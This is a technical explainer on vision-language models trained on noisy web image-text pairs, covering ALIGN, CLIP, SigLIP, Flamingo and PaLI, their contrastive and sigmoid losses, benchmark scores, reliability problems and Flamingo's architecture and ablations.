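# Vision-language models trained on noisy web image-text pairs: ALIGN, Flamingo, PaLI and PaLI-X, and their reliability

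## Image-text pairs from the web and the models trained on them

A vision-language model is a neural network, or several joined together, that processes both images and text. It may caption a photograph, answer a question about it, or pick the sentence that fits it best from a list. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, lists search, document reading, assistive tools and robotics among their uses. Most of these models learned to connect words with images using data from the web. Developers take an image and a piece of text from the same web page, called an image-text pair, and train the model as if the two belonged together. The text is usually alt-text, the words in a page's code that are meant to describe an image to people who cannot see it.

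*Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) shows six randomly sampled image-text pairs from the training data of ALIGN, a model that Google published that year. One image has the alt-text "motorcycle front wheel", which is about as good as alt-text gets. It names an object and the part in view, but leaves out the colour, the setting and everything else in the frame. The label "file frankfurt airport skyline 2017 05 jpg" is only a file name, but a usable one. "St oswalds way and shops" is vaguer. It may mean something to a person who knows the street, but for a learner "shops" is the only word with a recognisable look. The text "thumbnail for version as of 21" is the start of a time stamp that MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, puts beside old versions of an uploaded file, whatever the file shows.

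Jia and colleagues removed any alt-text that more than ten images shared, such as "1920x1080" or "alt_img", and any shorter than three words or longer than twenty. The thumbnail label presumably remained because its time stamp makes each copy different.

### How a network learns from a pair

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the largest version of ALIGN, the list has 1,376 entries. The individual entries have no readable meaning, but the direction of the whole list, pictured as an arrow, represents the content. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, and a photograph of a dog had the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the text "a dog" had (0.6, 0.8) and the text "an invoice" had (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products gives the photograph a score of 0.96 with "a dog" and 0.28 with "an invoice". The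 score is higher when the two arrows point in more similar directions.

Many encoders are transformers, networks that take in a sequence and let each element draw information from all the others. In "the dog behind the fence barked", a transformer can connect "barked" with "dog" despite the words between them. The elements are tokens (words or pieces of words) for text and small square patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels each, for images.

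A language model, nowadays nearly always a transformer too, gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplied together, these give the probability of a whole text. For "a dog barked" the product is

$$P(\text{a}) \times P(\text{dog} \mid \text{a}) \times P(\text{barked} \mid \text{a dog})$$

where the upright bar means "given that the text so far is".

A language model generates text by repeatedly picking a likely next token and appending it. A vision-language model that generates text does the same, but the probability of each token also depends on the image.

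Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, this is commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, which is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. After each batch of examples processed together, the training program adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss. ALIGN used batches of 16,384 pairs and a contrastive loss, which fell when the original pairs scored above all other pairings in the batch. For each image, the loss treated the text paired with it as correct and the other 16,383 texts as wrong, although nobody had checked whether the paired text described the image.

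### From hand-labelled sets to the web

The older way to build an image dataset was to pay people to label the images. ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled images, took more than 25,000 workers to sort 14 million images into 22,000 categories, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name. A model trained on such a dataset recognises only the listed categories until people label more. Full sentences cost more than category labels. COCO, for years the standard captioning dataset, has around 120,000 images, each with five captions from paid annotators.

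Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptual Captions*, collected images and their alt-text from billions of web pages. An automatic pipeline discarded most of the candidates and rewrote others. Nobody had to write captions by hand, but the cleaning kept the dataset small. Its own page, Google's *Conceptual Captions*, lists 3,318,333 training pairs.

In 2021, two matching models, which score how well an image and a text fit, were trained on data that had not gone through most of that cleaning. OpenAI built CLIP's dataset around a list of common visual concepts from English Wikipedia. For Google's ALIGN, Jia and colleagues used no such list. They followed the Conceptual Captions recipe without most of its cleaning steps and collected 1.8 billion pairs, more than five hundred times as many as Conceptual Captions contains. They acknowledged that they were trading quality for scale.

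A matching model can only score texts that somebody supplies, so it cannot write a caption or answer an open question. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, gave this limit as a reason for building a model that generates text. DeepMind trained Flamingo on ALIGN's 1.8 billion pairs, 312 million more pairs collected for their longer and better descriptions, 27 million short videos with text, and 43 million web pages of interleaved data, meaning text and images kept in their original order. For Google's PaLI, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *PaLI*, gathered 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages, scored the pairs for quality and trained on the best tenth. Google had thus returned to strict filtering within about a year of ALIGN, when its cleaning was at its lightest. For PaLI's successor, Chen, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *PaLI-X*, again used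 roughly a billion of these images but enlarged the network from 17 to 55 billion weights.

Developers have since moved from selecting web text to replacing it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes using an earlier model to rewrite web captions in more detail, then removing duplicates and adding filtered web pages and books as interleaved data. It is hard to tell how far the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 do the same. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which EU law requires for the Gemini 3 Pro family, gives the size of the image data only as one of three bands, the highest being "more than 1 billion images", and names no datasets. In *Gemma 4* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin gave a nearly identical Google summary about 7 out of 100 for transparency on public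 data sources.

### Random mismatch and systematic distortion

Jia and colleagues concluded that the scale of their data "can make up for its noise". Whether that is true depends on the kind of noise.

In a random mismatch, the text is unrelated to its image, as if it came from another page. In a hypothetical collection, one text in five is mismatched this way, and one text in a hundred contains the word "dog". Of 1,000 dog photographs, 800 have their own text. If all 800 of those texts mention a dog, and about two of the 200 mismatched texts do too, the total is about 802. Among 1,000 cat photographs, only mismatched texts mention a dog, again about two. Without mismatches, the counts would be 1,000 and 0. The mismatches weaken the association between the word and dog photographs but don't reverse it, and chance affects the comparison less as the number of photographs grows.

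Systematic distortion occurs when web text regularly misdescribes images or leaves things out. People who write alt-text seldom mention what any viewer would take for granted, such as that the grass is green or that there is only one dog. Collecting more data doesn't change the share of captions that include such details. If five in a thousand dog captions give a number, then five thousand in a million do. But the model does see more of these rare captions in total, so scale may partly make up for omissions. Regular misstatements are worse because more data from the same sources reinforces them. If picture agencies habitually label women in white coats as nurses, a model trained on another billion of their pairs will learn the error more firmly, because it learns to match the captions even when they misdescribe the images.

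Some real pairs do not fit neatly into either category. The thumbnail label is as uninformative as a stray text, but it appears only with images from certain sites, and a model could learn to associate it with the maps and diagrams common there. Jia and colleagues based their conclusion on overall test scores, which this kind of distortion would barely affect. They end their paper by calling for further analysis of stereotypes, mislabelled religious and cultural items, and skewed performance across groups of people.

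### The main scores

Zero-shot accuracy measures how often a model sorts images correctly into classes named in words, without training on labelled examples of the task. To tell dogs from cats, a matching model scores each photograph against "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the description with the higher score. On the standard ImageNet test, which has 1,000 classes, ALIGN reached 76.4% and CLIP 76.2%. Accuracy depends partly on how the class descriptions are worded, and ALIGN gained 2.9 points when its developers averaged over several phrasings.

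Recall at 1, or R@1, is the share of searches in which the first result is correct. When a model searches COCO's 5,000 test images for "two giraffes drinking at a pond", the only correct result is the photograph for which an annotator wrote that caption. The measure is harsh, since a different photograph of two drinking giraffes counts as a miss. Without training on COCO, ALIGN ranked the correct photograph first for 45.6% of captions and CLIP for 37.8%.

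Researchers usually score model-written captions with CIDEr, which compares runs of one to four words with captions by several people. It gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, so "frisbee" counts for more than "a". If people wrote "a brown dog catches a red frisbee", then "a dog catches a frisbee" scores well and "an animal outdoors" scores badly. But "a brown dog catches a blue frisbee" also scores well, although the color is wrong. CIDEr scores are not percentages and often exceed 100. On COCO, Flamingo scored 113.8 with 32 examples in its input, and PaLI scored 149.1 after further training on the task.

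The widely used VQAv2 test measures question-answering accuracy by comparing the model's answer with those of ten people. If the question is "What is the dog catching?", a model that answers "frisbee" gets full or nearly full marks if at least three of the ten wrote the same, and part marks if one or two did. An equivalent answer, such as "a flying disc", may get no marks. PaLI scored 84.3% and PaLI-X 86.1%.

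These scores can change by quite different amounts between the same two models. PaLI-X has more than three times as many weights as PaLI, but its COCO CIDEr score is only 0.1 higher. On counting questions that involve a description, such as "how many giraffes are drinking water", accuracy rose from 70.9% to 75.6%, an improvement in visual understanding that is not apparent from the captioning score.

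### Senses of reliability

A model can do well on a benchmark and fail on images of another kind, a problem researchers call distribution shift. OpenAI reported that CLIP can read a fair amount of printed text in images but got only 88% of handwritten digits right, against 99.75% for people. When the company fitted a simple classifier on top of CLIP using ImageNet's labelled examples, accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost ten percent, but average accuracy on seven other test sets meant to measure robustness did not improve.

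A model that ignores word order can't tell "a dog chasing a man" from "a man chasing a dog", and one that ignores negation may match "a street with no cars" to a photograph of cars. These errors may barely lower a model's score on an ordinary search test, because few of the other photographs show the same things in a different arrangement. Only pairs of sentences built to differ in one respect will expose them.

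Text-generating models can also hallucinate, meaning that they describe something that is not in the image. For example, a model may mention a frisbee in the caption for a photo of a dog in a park because the two often appear together in the training text, even though the photo shows no frisbee. A hallucination reads as smoothly as a true statement, and users who rely on alt-text because they cannot see the image have no way to notice it.

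Finally, performance may vary across people and places. A model with 90% accuracy overall could have 95% accuracy on photographs from the countries that supply nine tenths of the test set and 45% on photographs from everywhere else.

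## How ALIGN and CLIP learn to match images with text

ALIGN has two encoders that work separately until the last step. The image encoder is EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network that applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in a picture. The text encoder is BERT-Large, a transformer. Jia and colleagues started both from random weights, so ALIGN learned all its connections between words and pictures from its 1.8 billion web pairs.

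During training, ALIGN resizes each image to 346 by 346 pixels, cuts out a random square of 289 by 289 and flips some of the squares left to right. Flipping adds a little noise, because a flipped picture no longer fits a caption such as "a dog to the left of a car". BERT-Large turns the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an extra layer gives it as many numbers as the image's embedding. Both embeddings are then normalised, or scaled to length one, so the score for an image and a text depends only on the directions of their embeddings and lies between −1 and 1.

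Because the encoders don't interact, a search service can embed its images once, store the results and run only the text encoder for each new query. According to Jia and colleagues, models that compare image and text inside the network are orders of magnitude slower and impractical for real search systems. The disadvantage of ALIGN's design is that the image encoder has to summarise a picture without using the query.

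### The contrastive loss

Each of 1,024 processor cores handled 16 pairs at a time, and the program pooled their embeddings into the full batch of 16,384. The loss has two halves. In the first, the model has to pick out the right text for each image:

$$L_{\text{image to text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\sigma}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\sigma}}$$

In the second, it has to pick out the right image for each text:

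$$L_{\text{text to image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\sigma}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\sigma}}$$

$N$ is the number of pairs in the batch, and $s_{ij}$ is the score of the image in pair $i$ with the text in pair $j$, so $s_{ii}$ is the score of an original pair. The score is $s_{ij}=x_i^\top y_j$, the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the image's embedding $x_i$ and the text's embedding $y_j$. The exponential function, $e$ to the power of a number (also written exp), is always positive, so dividing one exponential by the sum of all of them gives a share between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the text belongs to the image. The negative natural logarithm turns that probability into a loss, as in a language model, and the rest of the formula averages the loss over the batch. Training lowers the sum of the two halves.

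The remaining symbol, $\sigma$, is the temperature. The scores are divided by it, so a small temperature magnifies the differences between them. Without it the model could hardly learn. Suppose an image scored a perfect 1 with its own text and −1 with all 16,383 others. With a temperature of 1, its own text would still get a probability of only 0.045%, because there are so many other texts. Jia and colleagues trained the temperature along with the weights. It started at 1.0 and ended near 1/64, with most of the drop in the first 100,000 of 1.2 million steps.

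### A stray text among three

To see the effect of a mismatched pair, suppose an image scores 0.30 with text A, 0.25 with text B and 0.20 with text C, and the temperature is 1/64. Dividing the scores by the temperature gives 19.2, 16 and 12.8, which the first half of the loss turns into probabilities of 95.9%, 3.9% and 0.16%.

If text A is the image's pair, the loss is −log 0.959, or about 0.042. If text A belongs to another image and the pair is text C, a stray file name, the loss is about 6.44, some 155 times larger. What changes the weights is the slope of the loss, the push it exerts on each score. For the paired text the push is upward, and its size is one minus the text's probability. For every other text it is downward, and its size is the text's probability. (Both leave out a constant factor of 64 from the temperature.)

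| Text | Score | Probability | Push if A is the pair | Push if C is the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.959 | +0.041 | −0.959 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.039 | −0.039 | −0.039 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.002 | −0.002 | +0.998 |

So training pushes the stray file name's matching score up roughly 25 times as strongly as it would a good caption's, and nearly all of the downward push falls on the text that fits the image best.

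The example leaves out label smoothing, which Jia and colleagues set to 0.1. With smoothing, the target for the paired text is about 90% instead of 100%, and the remaining 10% is spread evenly over the batch. This limits the push on a stray text to about 0.9, which is only a small reduction.

Chuang, Hjelm and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Contrastive Learning against Noisy Views*, analysed the slope of this kind of loss and found the same emphasis on low-scoring pairs. The emphasis is useful on clean data, where a low-scoring pair is one the model has yet to learn, but on noisy data it gives the most weight to false pairs. They proposed a loss with an adjustable setting that can shift the weight towards pairs that already score well. They kept the setting in the lower half of its range because shifting all the way would neglect unusual true pairs. For example, a photograph of a hairless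 dog with the text "our dog Bella" may score as low as a photograph paired with a stray file name, so the score alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

Large training updates from randomly mismatched pairs need not ruin the model, because they point in different directions and largely cancel over many pairs. When the text misdescribes images in a consistent way, the updates add up and the model learns the error. As it does, it scores the misdescribed pairs higher, and they no longer produce a high loss.

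### Other texts that also fit

The contrastive loss treats every text in the batch except the image's own as a mismatch. If one text in a thousand would suit a photograph of a beach, a batch of 16,384 contains about 16 such texts, and the loss pushes down the scores of all but one. Researchers call the wrongly rejected texts false negatives. If two captions in a batch are identical, the model can give each a probability of at most one half, so the loss for either image cannot fall below 0.69.

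Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* that larger batches contain more false negatives. Jia and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained ALIGN further on small captioning datasets, so they cut the batch size to 2,048 for that stage.

In *FFF*, Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2024) looked for false negatives in batches of only 1,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions. They used CLIP to rank all the texts for each image, and other texts often ranked above the image's own. For one old street photograph, a text from another pair, "looking east along a city from 1930s", ranked above the photograph's own text, "looking west that 's the old building on the far right". Many of the higher-ranked texts would have served as captions, but some were plainly wrong, so the rankings do not give a count of false negatives.

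In medicine, the same finding recurs across patients, so the same sentence can appear in several examination reports. *SentZero* (2026), a method for chest X-rays, handles these repeated sentences by adding a second loss that pulls an image's most relevant patches towards the sentence. The contrastive loss still treats the sentence as a mismatch for the whole image.

### Embedding size, batch and temperature

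Jia and colleagues tested their settings one at a time on a smaller version of ALIGN with 640-entry embeddings. The first two columns of results give R@1 on COCO for models not trained on it. The third gives the share of ImageNet test images whose nearest training image, by embedding, belongs to the same class.

| Setting | Image to text | Text to image | ImageNet neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 640 entries, all other texts and images in the batch, learned temperature | 51.7 | 37.5 | 64.6 |
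| 320 entries | 50.3 | 34.1 | 64.0 |
| 160 entries | 47.0 | 34.4 | 63.7 |
| 80 entries | 42.0 | 29.3 | 61.9 |
| Half of the wrong pairings | 50.2 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| A quarter of the wrong pairings | 48.7 | 35.8 | 63.3 |
| Temperature fixed at 1/128 | 52.2 | 36.5 | 64.8 |
| Temperature fixed at 1/64 | 52.2 | 37.3 | 64.8 |
| Temperature fixed at 1/32 | 39.6 | 26.9 | 61.2 |

A short embedding hurts search much more than classification, presumably because a caption mentions more than one object. Comparing each image with fewer wrong texts also lowers the scores, so at this scale the benefit of a large batch outweighs the harm from its extra false negatives.

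The temperature matters most. Doubling it from 1/64 to 1/32 lowers scores by more than ten points in both kinds of search, while halving it changes little. At 1/32, text A in the worked example would get a probability of 80% instead of 96%. In a full batch, thousands of slightly worse texts would each get a small probability, and their total would outweigh the right text's.

### From class names to a classifier

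A matching model has no built-in list of classes. For the zero-shot test on ImageNet, a program inserts each of the 1,000 class names into a prompt, which is a sentence template such as "A photo of a …", and the text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding. The last layer of an ordinary classifier also holds one list of numbers per class, but those numbers are set by training on labelled pictures. The text encoder computes the embeddings from the prompts once, and the program can reuse them for any number of pictures.

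Jia and colleagues averaged the embeddings of many templates for each class and normalised the average, which added 2.9 points to ALIGN's accuracy. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that CLIP gained 1.3 points from using the plain template instead of the bare class name, and another 3.5 from averaging 80 templates.

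The CLIP paper gives two reasons why the wording matters. First, class names can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for cranes that lift loads and another for cranes that fly, and "boxer" in a set of pet pictures means a dog. Second, CLIP's training texts are seldom single words. This must be even more true of ALIGN's, since its filters removed every text shorter than three words.

On average over 20 datasets, this use of CLIP was as accurate as a classifier fitted to CLIP's own image embeddings with four labelled pictures per class. It did poorly at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph nodes, counting objects in a scene and estimating the distance to the nearest car. Web captions rarely give such details. The text side also limited accuracy. On most datasets, a simple classifier fitted to the same image embeddings with all the labelled pictures did 10 to 25% better,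 so the embeddings contained distinctions that the class names did not capture.

### CLIP's query list and its choice of task

CLIP uses nearly the same loss as ALIGN, with a batch of 32,768. Its best version uses a transformer to encode images and a smaller transformer to encode text. The two models differ more in their data. For ALIGN, Jia and colleagues kept alt-text in roughly the proportions found on the web. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues started from 500,000 queries: every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, frequent two-word combinations, the titles of much-searched articles and the entries of a lexical database. They then collected 400 million pairs whose text contained a query, with a limit of 20,000 pairs per query to keep common words from crowding out rare ones.

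ALIGN trained on more than four times as many pairs as CLIP, but the two models scored almost the same on ImageNet. On COCO, ALIGN leads by nearly eight points at finding images from text, but the models are nearly tied at finding text from images, with 58.6% for ALIGN and 58.4% for CLIP. Their encoders differ as well as their data, so these results can't show how much the query list used to build CLIP's dataset helped.

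Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict captions word by word. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a model that only predicted which words occur in the caption, in any order. Replacing that prediction with the contrastive loss made learning another four times faster. The researchers attribute this to the variety of words that appear beside web images, which makes predicting the exact words harder than recognising which text belongs to an image. The contrastive loss also lets the model ignore any detail that does not help to tell one text in the batch from another.

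### Scoring each pair separately

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the competition among texts with a yes-or-no question about every pairing. Their model is called SigLIP. Its loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i^\top y_j+b)\right)}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 if image $i$ and text $j$ come from the same pair and −1 if they do not. The number $t$ stretches the scores, as dividing by the temperature does in ALIGN, and $b$ shifts them. Training adjusts both. In a batch of 16,000, there are about 16,000 right pairings and 268 million made-up ones, so "no" is nearly always the correct answer. Zhai and colleagues set $b$ to −10 at the start so that the model begins by answering "no".

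This loss still responds strongly to stray texts. In the earlier example of three texts, setting $t$ = 64 and $b$ = −16 makes a score of 0.25 count as undecided. A stray pair at 0.20 then gets an upward push of 0.96, while a good pair at 0.30 gets 0.04. A text that fits the image but comes from another pair gets a downward push of 0.96 if it scores 0.30. Zhai and colleagues call the assumption that other texts don't fit the image "noisy and imperfect".

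The sigmoid loss treats each image-text pairing independently. This saves memory because the chips don't need the sum over the whole batch. It also lets one image have several correct texts, which the standard contrastive loss doesn't allow. Bulat and colleagues used this to mark an image and a text as a match if the two were similar enough, or if the image was similar enough to the text's original image. Similarity between the text and the image's original caption also counted, but only if the text matched the image fairly well. Together with several machine-written captions per image, this raised accuracy by about 6% on average over 11 recognition datasets.

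Zhai and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the training data by replacing images with noise, replacing texts with random tokens or shuffling the pairs. SigLIP continued to outperform a model trained with the contrastive loss as the corruption increased. These corruptions are all random, so the test does not measure the effect of systematic distortion.

Zhai and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss clearly outperformed the contrastive loss at batch sizes below about 16,000 pairs. The sigmoid loss did best at 32,000, and both losses got worse at 307,000. In another experiment, the model did almost as well when trained with only the highest-loss wrong pairings as with all of them, but training failed with only the easiest. This suggests that the model learns from wrong pairings mainly when the text nearly fits the image. These pairings also include false negatives, whose texts do fit,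 which may be why false negatives are hard to get rid of.

Contrastive learning on noisy web data is still the dominant approach to learning visual representations, according to Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, who trained SigLIP models on up to 100 billion pairs. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) kept SigLIP's sigmoid loss and added other training tasks. A text generator attached to the image encoder writes captions and locates the things they mention. In the last fifth of training, the encoder also learns to predict what an averaged copy of itself computes from a whole image, given only part of the image or the image with half its patches hidden. At the same encoder size and image resolution, ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.7% with SigLIP to 79.1% with SigLIP 2, and COCO text-to-image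 R@1 rose from 47.4% to 53.2%. The largest SigLIP 2 model reaches 85.0% on ImageNet and 56.1% on COCO.

### What one embedding per image can hold

Adding or subtracting ALIGN's embeddings can combine the meanings of images and words. Jia and colleagues added a word's embedding to a picture's and used the sum to search 160 million images. Adding "beige" to a picture of black shoes found similar shoes in beige, and subtracting the word for an object could find similar scenes without it. They showed selected examples and did not report a success rate.

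Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that this additive structure is also a trap. An image of a car and a ball has to score well with "car" and with "ball" and badly with everything else, so its embedding should lie midway between those of the two objects. Colour can shift an object's embedding only slightly, because a red car must stay closer to a black car than to a ball. If "red" shifts every object in the same direction, then a red car with a black ball and a black car with a red ball get the same embedding:

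$$\text{car}+\text{red}+\text{ball}+\text{black}=\text{car}+\text{black}+\text{ball}+\text{red}$$

Kang and colleagues derive similar conflicts for positions and negation. In their analysis, the vector for "not a dog" has to point the opposite way from the vector for "a dog". This makes "not a dog" and "not a cat" no more similar than "a dog" and "a cat", although both negations are true of nearly every picture.

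The premise about colour is the weak one, because it does not hold for real embeddings. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, fitted simple classifiers to CLIP's embeddings of computer-drawn scenes with two coloured shapes. The classifiers identified the colour of a particular shape correctly 96% of the time on combinations they had not seen before, where guessing would give 12%. With encoders that the researchers trained to register only which colours were present, the figure was 66%. Yet CLIP itself chose the true caption over one with the colours swapped only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

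The image and text embeddings both record which colour belongs to which shape, but the similarity score between them barely reflects this. Koishigarina and colleagues improved the matching without changing either encoder, by training one linear transformation with swapped captions and applying it to the text embeddings. The mismatch probably arises because an ordinary training batch rarely contains two texts that name the same objects with their colours swapped, so the contrastive loss does little to align this part of the embeddings.

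Another limit holds no matter how a model is trained. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how long embeddings must be if some query is to exist for every possible set of $k$ items out of $n$, with each item in the set scoring at least $2\gamma$ above all the rest. Two different sets then need queries that lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, and only so many points fit on a sphere at that spacing. The number of entries $d$ must satisfy

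$$d \ge \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of possible sets. For sets of 1,000 out of 100,000 pictures and a gap of 0.2, the formula requires 2,334 entries, and about 1,500 even if the gap is only 0.05. ALIGN has 1,376. Most of those sets are jumbles that nobody would search for, but Weller and colleagues argue that queries joining several conditions with "and" or "or" call for ever more of them. The standard benchmarks come nowhere near this limit. In a COCO search, with one correct picture among 5,000 and a gap of 0.2, the formula requires four entries.

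## How Flamingo, PaLI and PaLI-X generate text from images

A matching model reduces each image to one embedding so that it can score the image against any text. Flamingo, PaLI and PaLI-X generate text and don't need that score. They use the image encoder's output before the encoder averages its features over the whole picture. This output consists of many lists of numbers, called visual tokens, and the language model can draw on different tokens for different words.

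Google and DeepMind built all three models from an image encoder and a language model that had already been trained separately. When Chen and colleagues trained a small PaLI with 3 billion weights from random weights instead, its CIDEr score on COCO fell from 141.4 to 72.8.

### One image through Flamingo

Given a photograph of a dog catching a frisbee, Flamingo resizes it to fit a square of 320 by 320 pixels. The image encoder, a convolutional network with 435 million weights, then turns it into a grid of features. Alayrac and colleagues had trained this encoder with a contrastive loss on ALIGN's pairs and the 312 million pairs with longer text. They then discarded the text encoder trained alongside it and froze the image encoder.

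Next, a small transformer called the Perceiver Resampler, with 194 million weights, condenses the grid into 64 visual tokens. It works by cross-attention, a step in which the elements of one sequence draw information from another. The resampler has 64 learned lists of numbers, called queries, which start out the same for every image. Each position in the grid supplies a key, which determines how well it matches a query, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. For one query $q$, the output is

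$$\sum_j a_j v_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q\cdot k_m}}$$

where $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of position $j$, and the dot stands for the sum of products that ALIGN uses as its score. (In practice the program also divides this sum by a constant.) The shares $a_j$ add up to one, so each query collects a weighted average of the grid, with the most weight on the positions that match it best. After six such layers there are 64 tokens, however large the grid was. A video of several frames also yields 64.

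The visual tokens then go to the language model, a frozen copy of DeepMind's Chinchilla with 70 billion weights in 80 layers. Alayrac and colleagues inserted 12 new cross-attention layers, one before every seventh original layer, with a total of 10 billion weights. In these new layers, the text tokens supply the queries, and the visual tokens supply the keys and values. When the text so far is "a dog catches a", the last word can draw on whichever visual tokens record the frisbee.

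The new layers start from random weights, and their output would at first only disturb a language model that already works. A gate prevents this:

$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha)\,f(h,v)$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers that represents a text token, $v$ stands for the visual tokens, $f$ is the new layer and $\alpha$ is a single number learned separately for each new layer. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and tanh(0) is 0. At the start of training $\alpha$ is 0, so Flamingo predicts exactly what Chinchilla would predict without an image. If $\alpha$ grows to 0.5, the gate, $\tanh(\alpha)$, lets through 46% of the new layer's output. In the 3-billion-weight Flamingo, the gates opened quickly at every depth.

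The whole model gives a text $y$ the probability

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}p(y_\ell\mid y_{<\ell},\,x_{\le\ell})$$

where $y_\ell$ is the text token at position $\ell$, $y_{<\ell}$ are the tokens before it and $x_{\le\ell}$ are the images before it. This is an ordinary language model's product of next-token probabilities, with the images added to what each prediction depends on.

If the input contains several images, each text token in Flamingo has direct access only to the last image before it. Information about earlier images reaches the token indirectly, through the text next to them. This lets a user demonstrate a task by giving up to 32 images with captions, followed by a new image, although Flamingo was trained on web pages with at most five images at a time. Its COCO score rises from 84.3 without example images to 103.2 with four and 113.8 with 32. For the 84.3 score, the input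 still included two sample captions without their images. When given only one sample caption, Flamingo tended to imitate it.

Alayrac and colleagues checked these choices with ablations, in which they changed or removed one part and retrained the model. They used the smallest Flamingo with four examples per task. For an overall score, they divided each of five test results by the best result published for that test at the time, then averaged the five ratios.

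| Design | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Standard design | 70.7 |
| Plain transformer instead of the resampler | 66.7 |
| Multilayer perceptron instead of the resampler | 66.6 |
| No tanh gate | 66.5 |
| Text has direct access to all earlier images | 63.5 |
| New layer before every second old layer, not every one | 68.2 |
| New layer before every fourth old layer | 68.8 |
| One new layer in the middle | 59.8 |

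A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network with a few layers and no attention. Giving Flamingo access to all earlier images probably hurts its performance because cross-attention has no clear way to tell them apart. Adding new layers at every fourth position instead of every position made training 66% faster but lowered the score by 1.9 points. Because of this trade-off, the larger Flamingo models have proportionally fewer new layers.

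### Four kinds of web data in one loss

Flamingo's training data came entirely from the web, with no labels made for machine learning. The program computes a loss for each kind of data, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{total loss}=\sum_{m}\lambda_m L_m$$

Here $\lambda_m$ is the weight of dataset $m$, and $L_m$ is the average of $-\log p(y\mid x)$ over the dataset's examples. The weight is 1.0 for the 43 million web pages, 0.2 for each of the two sets of image-text pairs (ALIGN's 1.8 billion and the 312 million with longer text), and 0.03 for the 27 million videos. Alayrac and colleagues found the weights by trial on a small model.

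ALIGN's pairs have the same weight as the longer pairs, although ALIGN has nearly six times as many, so the weights don't reflect each dataset's share of the data. In the ablations, each batch also contained equal numbers of both, so each longer pair appeared nearly six times as often as each ALIGN pair. The longer pairs came from fewer than ten websites chosen for their rich descriptions, and their texts average 20.5 tokens, compared with 12.4 for ALIGN's.

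The web pages contributed most. Removing them lowered the overall score from 70.7 to 53.4, while removing the image-text pairs lowered it to 60.9 and removing the videos lowered it to 67.3. A plausible reason is that a page with several images and surrounding text resembles a test input with several worked examples, whereas an isolated pair gives no practice in using one example to interpret the next.

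In the standard design, the training program processes a batch from each dataset before adjusting the network's weights. Adjusting them after every batch instead, while alternating between datasets, lowered the overall score to 62.9.

### The previous image or the next one

The code of a web page doesn't mark which image a sentence is about. One page may have "This is my dog!" above a photograph of the dog and "This is my cat!" above one of the cat, while another may put each line below its picture. Alayrac and colleagues assumed that the relevant image is either the last one before the text or the first one after it. Each time the program draws a page for training, it picks one of these two rules at random, with equal odds, and applies it to all the text on the page. In the first example, choosing the previous image would match the line about the cat with the photograph of the dog. Because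 the choice is random, it is wrong about half the time.

The coin toss scored 70.7 overall, against 69.6 for always using the previous image and 70.4 for always using the next. Alayrac and colleagues suggest that the randomness may help in the way that flipping or recolouring training images does. But they ran each setting only once, and differences this small may be due to chance. In the same series, a model with new layers before every fourth old layer scored 0.6 points higher than one with new layers before every second, although more new layers should, if anything, help. The effect of image choice also varied between tests. Compared with the coin toss, always using the next image scored 5.2 points lower on COCO captioning but 1.2 points higher on questions that need outside knowledge.

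The result also doesn't show that wrong pairings are harmless. The coin toss is wrong half the time regardless of page layout, while a fixed rule is wrong on every page with the opposite layout, so if half of all pages put the text first, all three settings produce the same number of wrong pairings. Measuring the harm would require a run with correctly matched pages, which nobody could supply at this scale.

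With a fixed rule, the program matches text to the wrong picture on pages with a certain layout every time it samples them. If museum sites put captions below pictures and shops put them above, the errors would fall on one of the two. The coin toss spreads the errors over all pages, making them less systematic and more random. The mismatches are also mild, since two pictures on the same page usually have something in common.

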